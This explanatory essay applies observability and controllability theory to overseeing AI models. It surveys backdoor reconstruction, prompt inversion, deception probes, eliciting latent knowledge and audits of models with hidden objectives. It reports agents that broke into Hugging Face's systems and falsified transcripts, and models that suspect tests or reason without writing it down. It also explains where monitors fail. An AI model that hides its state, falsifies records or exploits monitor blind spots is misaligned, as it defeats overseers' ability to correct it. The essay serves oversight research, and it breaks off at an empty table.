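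Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studies the opposite strategy, in which the defender reconstructs the rule that triggers the backdoor. He assumes the attacker can plant the backdoor only through the labels of training examples. If such training teaches a model the secret rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. So an attacker cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the reconstruction succeeded together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both did no better than chance when it was a cryptographic key.

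The result does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights. It also assumes the defender already has examples of inputs that do and don't trigger the backdoor. Kaneko notes that access to a model's weights does not by itself provide such examples, and that an attacker can make triggers rare enough to be hard to find.

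## Are language models observable in the formal sense?

A plain language model, which chooses each word based on the text so far and has no other memory, is observable to anyone who has all of that text. If the model also has hidden instructions or a private memory, someone who reads only its words may not be able to work out its state. Premise 5, that text and actions do not determine a model's internals, is therefore true for some observers and false for others.

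### What counts as the state

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the most recent c tokens, its context window, it computes a score for every token that could come next. A selection rule picks one, the program adds it to the window, and the process repeats. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, wrote this loop in much the same form as Kalman's equations:

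x(t+1) = Ax(t) + bu(t)

u(t) = π(y(t))

y(t) = φ(x(t))

The state x is the context window. The matrix A moves every token back one place and drops the oldest, and b puts the new token u in the empty place. The neural network φ maps the window to the scores y, and the rule π uses them to pick a token, which becomes the next input u.

Other researchers treat the activations as the state. *Chaos in reason* (2026) follows the newest token's activations from one step to the next. In *When control meets large language models* (2026), Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues also take the activations as the state, with the next token's probabilities as the output. But an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, computes its activations from the text in the window using fixed weights, so anyone with the text and the weights can calculate them. The text therefore determines the probabilities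 of everything the model may write next, which makes it the state in Kalman's sense. The state is larger only if something outside the visible text affects later tokens, such as an instruction the user can't see.

### When the words reveal the state

In their first theorem, Liu and colleagues prove that the last t tokens of the window are reconstructible after t steps, and that the whole window is reconstructible once t reaches c. The newest token in the window is the one the model has just written, the one before it was written a step earlier, and so on. After c steps the window contains only tokens the model has written, so a reader who kept them has the whole state. If the window holds four tokens, a reader who never saw the prompt knows one of them after the first step and all four after the fourth.

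That reader may never learn what the prompt was, because the model's output has pushed it out of the context window. The current state is reconstructible although the initial one may not be observable, as with the memory cell that a controller keeps overwriting. A reader who also has the prompt knows the state from the start. In practice an overseer needs the prompt, since the model's output rarely fills a window of 100,000 tokens.

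The proof doesn't depend on what the network computes, so it would also work for a network of any size or for a table of random answers. The theorem shows that such a model has no hidden memory, which is useful to know, but it doesn't make the model's behaviour easier to understand.

### When the model feeds back vectors

Some designs feed a vector (a list of numbers) back into the model instead of a token. Liu and colleagues' second theorem is that some of these models are neither observable nor reconstructible. They prove this by constructing a model whose vectors always stay within a bounded region. The observer's reading is the same everywhere in that region, so it contains no information about the state.

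This construction works only if the observer reads something other than the vectors, because an observer who recorded the last c vectors would have the whole window, as in the first theorem. Suppose the observer reads only the text, and each vector contains two numbers. The printed word depends only on the first number, and the model copies the second forward unchanged. If the second number never affects the first, no amount of text will reveal it. If the model instead halved the second number at each step, the system would still be unobservable, but detectable.

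The theorem shows only that such models exist. A trained model that feeds back vectors might have a great deal of internal state that its readers cannot see, or almost none, and the only way to find out is to measure it.

### Experiments with hidden prompts and memory

Liu and colleagues made such measurements on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, two models that are small and old by current standards. They added one hidden slot in front of the user's text and filled it in four ways:

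- with a single token that never changed;
- with a vector that never changed, the average of ten random tokens;
- with a memory that stored a blend of the m tokens the model had scored highest at the previous step;
- with a memory that averaged such blends over all previous steps, giving less weight to older ones.

In the two memory cases, the observer knew the slot's initial contents but not the number m, which was between 1 and 20. The model always chose the highest-scoring token. For each user prompt, Liu and colleagues ran the model with many hidden settings, compared up to 100 tokens of output, and looked for the largest group of internal trajectories that produced identical text.

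With a hidden token, this group made up about 35% of all trajectories in GPT-2 and 20% in LLaMA-2-7B. With a hidden vector, the figures were about 70% and 15%, and with the one-step memory, about 80% and 30%. The model with the longer memory was not observable either. In these experiments, each hidden prompt had its own internal trajectory, so a provider who chose the prompt could choose among trajectories that the user couldn't tell apart.

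These shares depend on the user's prompt, but in the formal sense two states are indistinguishable only if no input separates them. Liu and colleagues searched for a user prompt that would make the output probabilities differ as much as possible between hidden tokens. On GPT-2, with 1,000 possible hidden tokens, the best prompt they found reduced the largest group to about 1%, or ten tokens. It worked less well on the two kinds of memory. It was also a vector, so an ordinary user could not have typed it. As in Coron's example, the choice of input determines how much an observer can learn. It was still unknown whether some prompt could separate all the hidden tokens.

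### Recovering the prompt from activations

An observer who can read the activations is in a much stronger position. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a standard transformer two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. A map that never sends two inputs to the same result is called injective. Their proof has four steps:

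1. Take two different prompts and let h be the squared distance between their last-token activations, as a function of the model's weights. The network consists of smooth operations, so h is analytic.
2. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights have no chance of landing on it.
3. The function h is not zero everywhere, because one can choose weights by hand that keep the two prompts apart.
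4. Training starts from random weights, and a finite number of ordinary training steps almost surely doesn't move them onto the thin set.

Since only finitely many prompts fit in the context window, the result holds for all pairs of prompts at once. It can fail if somebody deliberately gives two tokens the same internal representation, or if the computer rounds the activations too coarsely. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) reports tests on Llama-3 and Qwen models that found no two prompts with the same activations at full precision or at 8 bits per number, but a few at 4 bits.

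Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the activations there. It recovered all of 100 20-token GPT-2 prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. The algorithm needs the weights and the activations at every position in one layer. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried a slower search that chooses each token only at the end, and recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly. Most of its errors were on common function words, and the mismatch between the activations jumped where each error began.

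Someone with white-box access, the ability to read a model's weights and activations, can therefore recover an instruction that is hidden from users. But this result recovers text from activations, so it doesn't help a user who sees only the model's replies. Knowing the prompt also isn't enough to predict what the model will do with it.

### Recovering the prompt from outputs

The model's output probabilities contain more information than the words it picks. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the injectivity result to these probabilities. Two hidden prompts that lead to the same top token will almost surely still give it slightly different probabilities. Liu and colleagues' experiments discarded that difference by always taking the top token. If a model instead samples its words at random, an observer can collect many replies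 and check which hidden prompt predicts them best. With unlimited samples, the true prompt predicts them better than any other.

However, the number of samples needed can be very large. If a token has probability 0.500 under one hidden prompt and 0.501 under another, and nothing else differs, telling the prompts apart with 95% reliability takes about 2.7 million samples. A provider may also filter replies or remove unlikely tokens before sampling, which breaks the assumptions of the proof.

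In practice, Hu and colleagues recovered the gist of a prompt. They told a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to love a certain animal, had it generate 10,000 sequences of numbers, and searched for an instruction that would explain those numbers. In 18 of 20 attempts, the search found an instruction that named the right animal, though the wording differed from the original. The search used the model's weights, so an ordinary user couldn't repeat it.

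Methods that use only outputs are also improving. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025) recovered hidden prompts from next-token probabilities over several steps, raising the share recovered exactly on one test set from 17% to 60%. According to a comparison in *PTP* (2026), an earlier method needs about 64 text replies per prompt, while a newer one needs only one. But if two prompts would have produced the same reply, such a method can only guess which is more likely. An overseer who needs to rule out a dangerous instruction needs more than a good guess, though one may be enough for an attacker who wants to steal a prompt.

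### Can a user steer the output?

Stefano Soatto and colleagues and Aman Bhargava and colleagues each studied controllability slightly earlier, in 2023. If the state is the window and a user can type every token in it, the state is trivially controllable, because typing c tokens replaces everything in the window. Controlling what the model writes next is harder.

Nosrati and colleagues set out the definitions from this work. The reachable set of a starting text contains every output that some added prompt can produce. A model is k–ε controllable on a collection of starting texts and target outputs if prompts of at most k tokens can produce all but a share ε of the targets. In a single attention layer, the component that mixes information between tokens, part of the starting text's contribution to the output points away from the target. If that part is larger than k times a certain constant,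 no prompt of k tokens can cancel it. Longer prompts can therefore reach more outputs, but the bound covers only one layer, not a whole model.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) measures the controllability of complete models without looking inside them. The input is what the user writes at each turn, and the output is a measured property of the reply, such as a formality score between 0 and 1. A model is controllable on a set of output values if, from every starting conversation and for every value in the set, some sequence of inputs reaches that value. Because no one can test every input, the paper relaxes this definition. It divides the scores into N bins, ignores any bin that randomly drawn inputs reach with a probability below p, and allows a small share α of starting conversations to fail.

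The researchers calculate how many samples they need by bounding the chance of missing a bin. The chance that m random inputs all miss a bin of probability p or more is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of missing any of N such bins is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. With 10 bins and p at 5%, 104 samples find all such bins with 95% confidence. The researchers repeat this for many starting conversations and keep only the bins that all of them reached. If each check is accurate, a bin that more than a tenth of conversations can't reach has less than a 0.25% chance of passing 57 checks.

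This guarantee needs no assumptions about how the model works, but it holds only for the chosen distribution of inputs. If one prompt in a million produces a harmful output, that output would almost certainly not appear among 104 samples. The method can therefore show that ordinary requests reach a wide range of outputs, but it can't rule out that some request reaches a forbidden one.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether they could control the formality of replies from three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, telling each model after every reply whether it had been too formal or too informal. Without examples in the prompt, none became fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The replies often overshot the requested formality, even though the feedback included both the requested value and the reply's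 score.

A model that can reach every value may also fail to produce the one a user asks for. With examples and five turns, Qwen3-4B's typical error was 0.09. With a single turn and no examples, even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was off by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. As in the linear case, a suitable input can exist even if the user can't find it.

Results varied widely between tasks. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing even or odd numbers and strings of a given length. The best image model was typically off by 3.5 when asked for between 0 and 20 objects. All these models are much smaller than the leading ones, and controllability generally improved with size, so the figures are weak evidence of what a current agent can do.

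### Models with a numerical memory

Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, has a state that looks much more like Kalman's. It keeps a numerical memory h of fixed size and updates it with each token:

h(t) = A(t)h(t−1) + B(t)x(t)

y(t) = C(t)h(t)

The matrices depend on the input, so Kalman's rank tests for constant matrices don't apply directly. Researchers have instead measured how strongly inputs affect each part of the memory and how strongly each part affects outputs. *GHOST* (Menezes and Kyrillidis, 2026) does this for Mamba-2, mainly in a version with 128 memory channels per layer. It multiplies each channel's squared value, a rough measure of controllability, by the channel's squared weight in the output, a rough measure of observability. It averages this product over sample text and removes the channels with the lowest scores.

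In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, removing the half of the channels with the lowest combined controllability and observability scores raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 13.2 to 14.2. Removing half by controllability alone raised it to 14.6, by observability alone to 16.2, and at random to 17.8. Much of the memory apparently has little effect on the output for ordinary text, so an overseer may not need to track all of it. But the scores are averages over encyclopedia articles, so a channel that mattered only after a rare trigger phrase would get a low score and could still be dangerous.

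In *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) calculated how much each token can affect later outputs in three Mamba models. The last third of the layers had 6 to 11 times as much influence as the first third. However, their abstract and results are inconsistent about whether early or recent tokens matter more, so their influence score is not yet a reliable guide. Nosrati and colleagues describe a "sparse Mamba" family whose matrices have controllable and observable forms by design.

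### What this means for agents

An agent may have hidden instructions, private memory, tools and reasoning in vectors at the same time. There seem to be no public figures on how common each of these was among agents in use in 2026, so an overseer has to find out which ones a particular agent has.

Hidden instructions are a problem mainly for outsiders. The company that wrote them can add them to its record of the conversation, and the first theorem then applies. The same agent can therefore be observable to its provider but not to its customers. Private memory is similar. If an agent saves notes in a text file and the overseer logs every change, the overseer can reconstruct the file's contents. If the overseer can't read the notes, they act like the hidden slot in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

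Tools add state outside the model. Suppose two agents have the same transcript and activations, but one has an unread email telling it to transfer money. The agents may behave differently once they open their inboxes, and nothing inside either model could have revealed this beforehand. When the agent reads the email, the message enters its context window and the overseer's record. To learn about it sooner, the overseer would have to check the inbox.

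Reasoning in vectors comes closest to the second theorem. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) studies models whose intermediate reasoning steps are vectors instead of words, and measures how far and how steadily the vectors move from step to step. A reader may be unable to work out these vectors from the final answer. But if the model computes them deterministically, a provider with the weights and a complete record of the inputs can recompute them.

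The second run has to match the first closely because attention can amplify small differences, as *Chaos in reason* points out. Differences in rounding between hardware might be enough to change the result. Saving the vectors during the original run avoids this problem, though the overseer still has to work out what they mean.

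## If every activation can be read, what is still missing?

A developer who runs a language model on its own computers can record every activation, so none of the model's internal state is hidden and the system is observable in Kalman's sense. Oversight is still hard because the recording consists of numbers, and the developer wants to know about properties such as whether the model is planning to deceive someone. To find out, the developer needs a function that maps the activations to the property of interest and a way to check that the function is right.

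### Why a full recording passes the rank test

If the output contains every state variable, then y = x and C is the identity matrix. Its n rows are linearly independent, so the system passes Kalman's test for any A, however large n is. A nonlinear system with this output is also observable, because two different states immediately produce different outputs. In both cases, any function of the state is functionally observable too.

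Keeping such a recording is harder. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each outputs 10,000 two-byte numbers per token. That is 2 megabytes per token, or 2 terabytes for a run of a million tokens. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) considers it infeasible to keep everything a model computes. A developer can instead save the text and recompute the activations later, but only if the model is still available.

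In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Henry, they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry found no mention of activations in METR's report or OpenAI's.

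### Numbers without labels

Even a complete recording doesn't come with an explanation of what each number means. Suppose a car's computer stores two numbers, a₁ = position + speed and a₂ = position − speed. Together they determine the car's state, but someone who doesn't know these formulas can't work out the car's speed from them.

If the reader knows that speed is some weighted sum of the two numbers, a₁ and a₂, two speedometer readings would be enough to find the weights. Suppose (a₁, a₂) is (4, 2) when the speed is 1 and (8, 2) when it is 3. The only weighted sum that fits both readings is (a₁ − a₂)/2, so the reader can use it to calculate the speed from then on.

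In the linear examples, the engineer already knew which combination of state variables mattered, because people had chosen the variables. Training produces a language model's activations, so engineers don't know in advance which combination of them would indicate the model's intentions. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026), Henry distinguishes being unable to look inside a model from not yet understanding what is there. He compares the second problem to studying a worm that has 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

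### How to train and test a probe

A probe is an attempt to learn the missing function from examples. For a property such as deception, a researcher would typically do the following:

1. Collect conversations and label each one as deceptive or honest.
2. Run the model on them and record its activations a at a chosen layer and token.
3. Fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·a + b is high for deceptive conversations and low for honest ones.
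4. Choose a threshold, and count how many deceptive and how many honest conversations the probe flags in a set that played no part in the fitting.

The last step shows whether the probe has only memorised its examples. But the test conversations usually come from the same source as the training ones, so both sets share any flaw in how the researcher produced or labelled them.

Confirmed real cases of deception are rare, so researchers stage them. Suppose they record 1,000 conversations and instruct the model to lie in half of them, which it does. A probe that detects only the instruction would get a perfect score, even on the test set, but it would miss a model that lied without being asked. Adding conversations in which the model is told to lie but refuses would separate the instruction from the lie, but the staged lies may still have other things in common that real ones lack.

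Testing the probe on real cases would be better, but a few are not enough. If a probe catches all 5 known real cases, its true detection rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. To show that it catches at least 90%, it would need to catch 29 out of 29, and those cases would have to be representative of the ones nobody has found.

Henry describes a 2021 case in which researchers found a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to encode a single concept, but the pattern did not hold on a different dataset. He also says that his own probes detect concepts and not intent, since a model that warns a user about a phishing email and a model that writes one both have to represent phishing. And he cites work by Bailey and colleagues, who reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though only with access to the probe or control over the model's training.

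Some properties are easier to label than an unspoken plan, which nobody can confirm from the agent's work. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is graded, and an investigator can often confirm it from the work, for example by finding code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal of reward hacking and describes probes that detect it in real time.

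### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, had described this gap several years earlier. In its example, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program uses the model to find actions whose predicted sensor readings look good. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras so that the pictures look fine whatever is really happening. The model may represent the tampering internally even though its predicted pictures do not show it. The problem is to get the model to report what it represents.

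An obvious approach is to train a "reporter" to read the model's activations and answer questions such as "has anyone tampered with the camera?", using cases where people can check and supply the correct answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, as summarised in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), describes two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator reports what the model internally represents, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the evidence they can see.

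Suppose people label 10,000 cases and get all of them right. Both reporters then answer all 10,000 correctly, so the training data gives no basis for choosing between them. They differ only where a person would be fooled, which is where the overseer needs the answer. Further access to the model would not help, because both reporters can already read every activation. An independent sensor on the camera would help with this kind of tampering, like the checksum in the earlier file example, but the overseer would have to think of each such sensor in advance.

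*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* also describes a way to avoid human labels. In 2022, Burns and colleagues searched a model's activations for directions that track truth, without using labels for which statements were true. One clue they used was that a statement and its negation should get opposite verdicts. But a misled person's beliefs can be just as consistent, so consistency alone doesn't separate the two reporters.

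In a talk on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano gave the simpler example of a video model that infers the positions and velocities of objects to predict the next frame. He argued that even a method that worked only in straightforward cases, where there is little doubt what the model knows, would provide much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely.

### A case where the right answer was known

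In one such case, the activations could be checked against the system's true state. Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States*, simulated linear systems of the kind Kalman studied, with random disturbances and sensor noise. The simplest had four state variables, two inputs and three outputs. They then trained a small network on only the inputs and outputs from 10,000 steps.

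The network receives the last ten inputs and outputs, stacked into one list, z. Its first layer, a matrix G₁, turns z into a few activations, and its second layer, G₂, turns those into a prediction of the next one or five outputs. Training only reduces the squared error of the predictions, and the hidden state is never given as an input or a target.

The state estimate appears in the activations anyway, for the following reason:

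1. The best estimate of the current state is that of the Kalman filter, x̂. Older readings matter less and less, so x̂ is very nearly a weighted sum of recent inputs and outputs, x̂ ≈ Mz.
2. The best prediction of the coming outputs is Ox̂, where O stacks C, CA, CA² and so on. A well-trained network therefore has G₂G₁ ≈ OM.
3. The network has only four activations to pass between its layers. If O has four independent columns, the two products can agree only if G₁z is x̂ in different coordinates, so that x̂ ≈ SG₁z for some invertible matrix S.

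Sattar and colleagues prove a precise version of this, in which the gap between SG₁z and x̂ shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of training data. No amount of data would determine S, because a change of coordinates doesn't alter the relation between inputs and outputs. Like a₁ and a₂ in the car, the activations are complete but unlabelled.

To test the result, the researchers generated a new record with different inputs, ran a Kalman filter with the true A, B and C, and fitted S to make the activations match the filter's estimates. They measured the match by R², the share of the variation in the estimates that the transformed activations account for. The mean R² was 0.998 when the network predicted five steps ahead and 0.999 when it predicted one, even though the theorem doesn't cover the one-step case, where three predicted outputs can't determine four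 state variables. The mean was about 0.995 for a simulated underwater vehicle with eight state variables and about 0.98 for an aircraft with ten, although one of the aircraft's variables reached only 0.82 to 0.84.

The matrix S is a probe, and the Kalman filter supplied its labels. That was possible because the researchers had written the equations of each system and could calculate the right answer at every step. They also tried networks with between one and ten activations. Four activations, the true number of state variables, gave the lowest training error (0.618), but seven gave 0.621. That difference is much smaller than the variation between runs, so the error alone would have been a poor guide to the size of the hidden state.

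Board games fall between these systems and ordinary language. Sattar and colleagues cite evidence that language models given a list of chess moves represent the position on the board, which anyone can work out from the moves and the rules. They also cite evidence that models confuse different positions that have the same legal moves. A model trained to predict may not keep distinctions that don't improve its predictions, so a property an overseer cares about might be missing from the activations or hard to read from them.

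### What auditors have gained from access

Another way to get a known answer is to plant a fault in a model and ask people to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective, to do whatever it believed the scoring system used in its training would reward. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts, did not find it.

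In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that some of the successful teams productively used interpretability tools, methods for working out what happens inside a model. But the exercise can't show how much those tools helped, because the successful teams also had the training data, and only one team had neither the tools nor the data.

A newer method, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), trains two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. On an automated benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these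 descriptions outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data.

The reward depends on reconstruction, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explicitly encourage faithful or easily interpreted descriptions. A description could contain a false sentence and still let the second copy rebuild the activation. When the researchers audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without writing that it did. They corroborated this with other methods, and an auditor would have to do the same for any single description.

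Changing a model's activations provides a different kind of check. Henry describes a test in which Anthropic researchers gave 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.5, each designed to tempt it into a misaligned action. The model never took that action, but in over 80% of the scenarios it wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers looked for directions in its activations that might represent this suspicion. They found some by comparing the model's activations on "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from these directions while it ran.

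The model mentioned tests less often, and when steered along some directions it took the misaligned action in up to 8 or 9% of cases. Steering along random directions had neither effect, which makes it unlikely that the researchers had simply damaged the model. But most settings gave rates between 0 and 5%, and a result of 0 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, so the smaller increases could be chance. Even the steered model's highest rate was no higher than its predecessor's, which was about 11%. Anthropic interpreted the results to mean that recognising a test had mostly reminded the model of its principles.

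This experiment required access to the weights and produced information that the original test had missed. It shows that the directions affect behaviour, which a probe's accuracy alone can't show. It is weaker evidence that the directions represent a belief about being tested, since steering away from "fictional" might also change how the model treats a scenario in other ways.

### How reliable can interpretability become?

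Amodei argues for interpretability partly because watching a model's behaviour is not enough. He compares looking for deceit in its outputs to asking people whether they are terrorists, since the answers may be informative but nobody should rely on them. He wants a kind of brain scan that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power, and he would bet strongly on getting one within five to ten years. He also reported Anthropic's goal of having interpretability reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

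Anthropic had found over 30 million features, combinations of neurons that correspond to recognisable concepts, in the medium-sized model Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. His team had traced only a few of the steps by which features combine, such as the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

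Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, once held a similar view but no longer does. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) accepts that a sophisticated model could fake good behaviour and that faking its internal processes seems much harder. But he thinks people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. The tools for reading activations make errors, and he adds that there is no ground truth to check their results against.

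Proving that something is absent is especially difficult. An auditor who has explained 99% of a model and found no deception can't rule out deception in the remaining 1%. One reader of Nanda's essay suggested running only the part of a model that people understand. Another replied that existing explanations cover perhaps 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of a model that they address. A reader who had worked in neuroscience doubted that easy access to every neuron would solve that field's basic problems, and expected that such access wouldn't solve them for neural networks either.

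Nanda thinks neither interpretability nor behavioural testing will make superintelligent systems highly reliable without a breakthrough. He tentatively suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He would still use interpretability, combined with other imperfect safeguards. In December 2025 his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. In a talk on that change, he cited the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one of his influences.

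Others have since become more optimistic. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neurons, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Henry points out that Cammarata's figures come from preliminary audits, and that his one example from a trillion-parameter model is a hand-picked slice. Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is only part of what an overseer needs. An intention may depend on how thousands of neurons interact over a long task, and someone would still have to check any claim about which pattern amounts to an intention.

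Amodei and Nanda disagree mainly about how reliably researchers can learn to interpret activations, and how soon. Neither doubts that a developer can record them, so a proof of observability would not settle their disagreement.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in Nanda's direction. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of the mechanisms inside neural networks, but now concentrates more on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its practical aims are to detect misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Turning activations into text, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do, could help with the first aim because it can reveal suspicions that a model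 never writes down.

One reason for the change is that reading what models write may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Investigations of past misconduct have also increased demand for interpretability, because they often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

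The tools are still changing quickly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers, which discards sources of noise that had corrupted the earlier version. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) calls the limits of many monitoring techniques "poorly understood".

An unreliable monitor can still add considerable safety if it fails in different cases from the other monitors. Suppose a monitor that reads text misses 10% of dangerous actions and one that reads activations misses 30%. If their failures are independent, only 3% of dangerous actions get past both. If the second monitor misses everything the first one misses, 10% still get past. To find out which case is closer to the truth, a developer needs a set of real actions that someone has confirmed to be dangerous by other means.

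## Can hidden state be estimated from behaviour alone?

A program can estimate a system's hidden state from its behaviour if different states lead to different behaviour and the program has an accurate model of how state affects behaviour. Many overseers have to rely on behaviour alone. A company that rents an AI model over the internet can't read its activations, and neither can an investigator who arrives after the developer has withdrawn the model.

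### One cycle of an estimator

Every state estimator needs a list of possible states, a model of how the state changes, and a model of how the state affects the outputs. For a linear system, the matrices A, B and C define both models. When the states are categories instead of numbers, the estimator keeps a probability for each category and updates it by Bayes' rule.

Suppose a monitor watches an AI agent that is fixing bugs in a program. The monitor's list has two states, "on task" and "off task", where an off-task agent is pursuing something nobody asked for. At each step, an agent that is on task has a 2% chance of going off task, and one that is off task has a 90% chance of staying there. An on-task agent opens an unrelated file in 5% of steps, and an off-task agent does so in 40%. If the monitor currently gives a 10% probability to "off task", its next cycle runs as follows:

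1. It predicts. The new probability of "off task" is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.108.
2. It compares the prediction with what happens. The agent opens an unrelated file. The probability that the agent is off task and does this is 0.108 × 0.4 = 0.043, and the probability that it is on task and does this is 0.892 × 0.05 = 0.045.
3. It corrects. The probability of "off task" is now 0.043/(0.043 + 0.045), or 49%.

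A second unrelated file at the next step would raise the estimate to 87%, and an ordinary step would lower it to 34%.

Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, applies the same formula to an investment agent that has to infer the hidden state of the economy. He stresses that the list of possible states is an assumption, and that better calibration can't fix a bad list. In his tests, a state labelled "Crisis" kept receiving a high probability while markets stayed fairly calm, perhaps because it also reflected several other kinds of uncertainty. The bug-fixing monitor could make the same mistake. An agent that is merely confused may also open many unrelated files, and a monitor with only two states would classify it as off task.

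### Estimates that contain no information

Now suppose an off-task agent opens unrelated files in only 5% of steps, the same rate as an on-task agent. If the monitor uses the correct rate, the observations cancel out of its calculation. Only the prediction step then changes the estimate, which settles at 1 in 6 whatever the agent does. If the monitor still uses 40%, a run of ordinary steps lowers the estimate to about 3%, which is falsely reassuring. In both cases the arithmetic is correct and the monitor reports a precise number.

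Aryan (2026) warns in *AID* that computing an estimate of a state does not show that the data determine the state uniquely. The paper concerns the servers that run AI models, and its example is a cache, a store of recent results that lets a server answer faster. Two caches can be equally full although only one holds the item that the next request needs. A forecast based only on how full the caches are must give both the same probability q of holding the item. The forecast is wrong by 1 − q for the cache that holds the item and by q for the other, so its error is at least one half for one of them.

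Aryan proves a version of this for any two models that fit the same records. Suppose their predictions about the effect of some action differ by γ, measured as the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Then any single forecast must be wrong by at least γ/2 under at least one of the models, because if both errors were smaller, the two predictions would differ by less than γ.

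Aryan also separates forecasting a system under its present operating rules from forecasting it after someone changes them. A representation can be good enough for the first and still leave out information the second requires. This matters for oversight because intervening changes the conditions that produced the data. A monitor trained on records of an agent with internet access might predict the agent's next action well but be no help in predicting what it would do without that access.

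### Training an aircraft to reveal its position

An observer can estimate an agent's hidden state well from its actions when the observer has an exact copy of the agent's policy. *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions* (Enriquez Fernandez and Bird, 2026) simulates a small fixed-wing aircraft that has to stay near a point on the ground. A neural network receives the aircraft's position and velocity relative to that point and chooses a bank angle, which sets how sharply the aircraft turns. The observer sees only the chosen bank angles and tries to estimate the position and velocity from them.

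The observer uses a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear systems, with a model of the aircraft's motion and a copy of the network. At each step it moves its state estimate forward with the model, runs the network on that estimate to predict the command, and corrects the estimate using the difference between the predicted and actual commands. The network therefore takes the place of the matrix C in a linear system.

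An aircraft cannot hover, so the easiest way for it to stay close to the target is to circle it. Because the bank angle is constant on a circle centred on the target, an observer who sees only the commands can tell that the aircraft is on the circle but not where on it.

Enriquez Fernandez and Bird trained one network with a reward only for staying near the target, and another with an additional reward that grew as the observer's estimate came closer to the true state. They then ran 14,500 simulated 200-second flights with each, starting the observer with random errors with a standard deviation of 50 metres in each direction.

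| | Reward for the task only | Reward for the task and the estimate |
|---|---|---|
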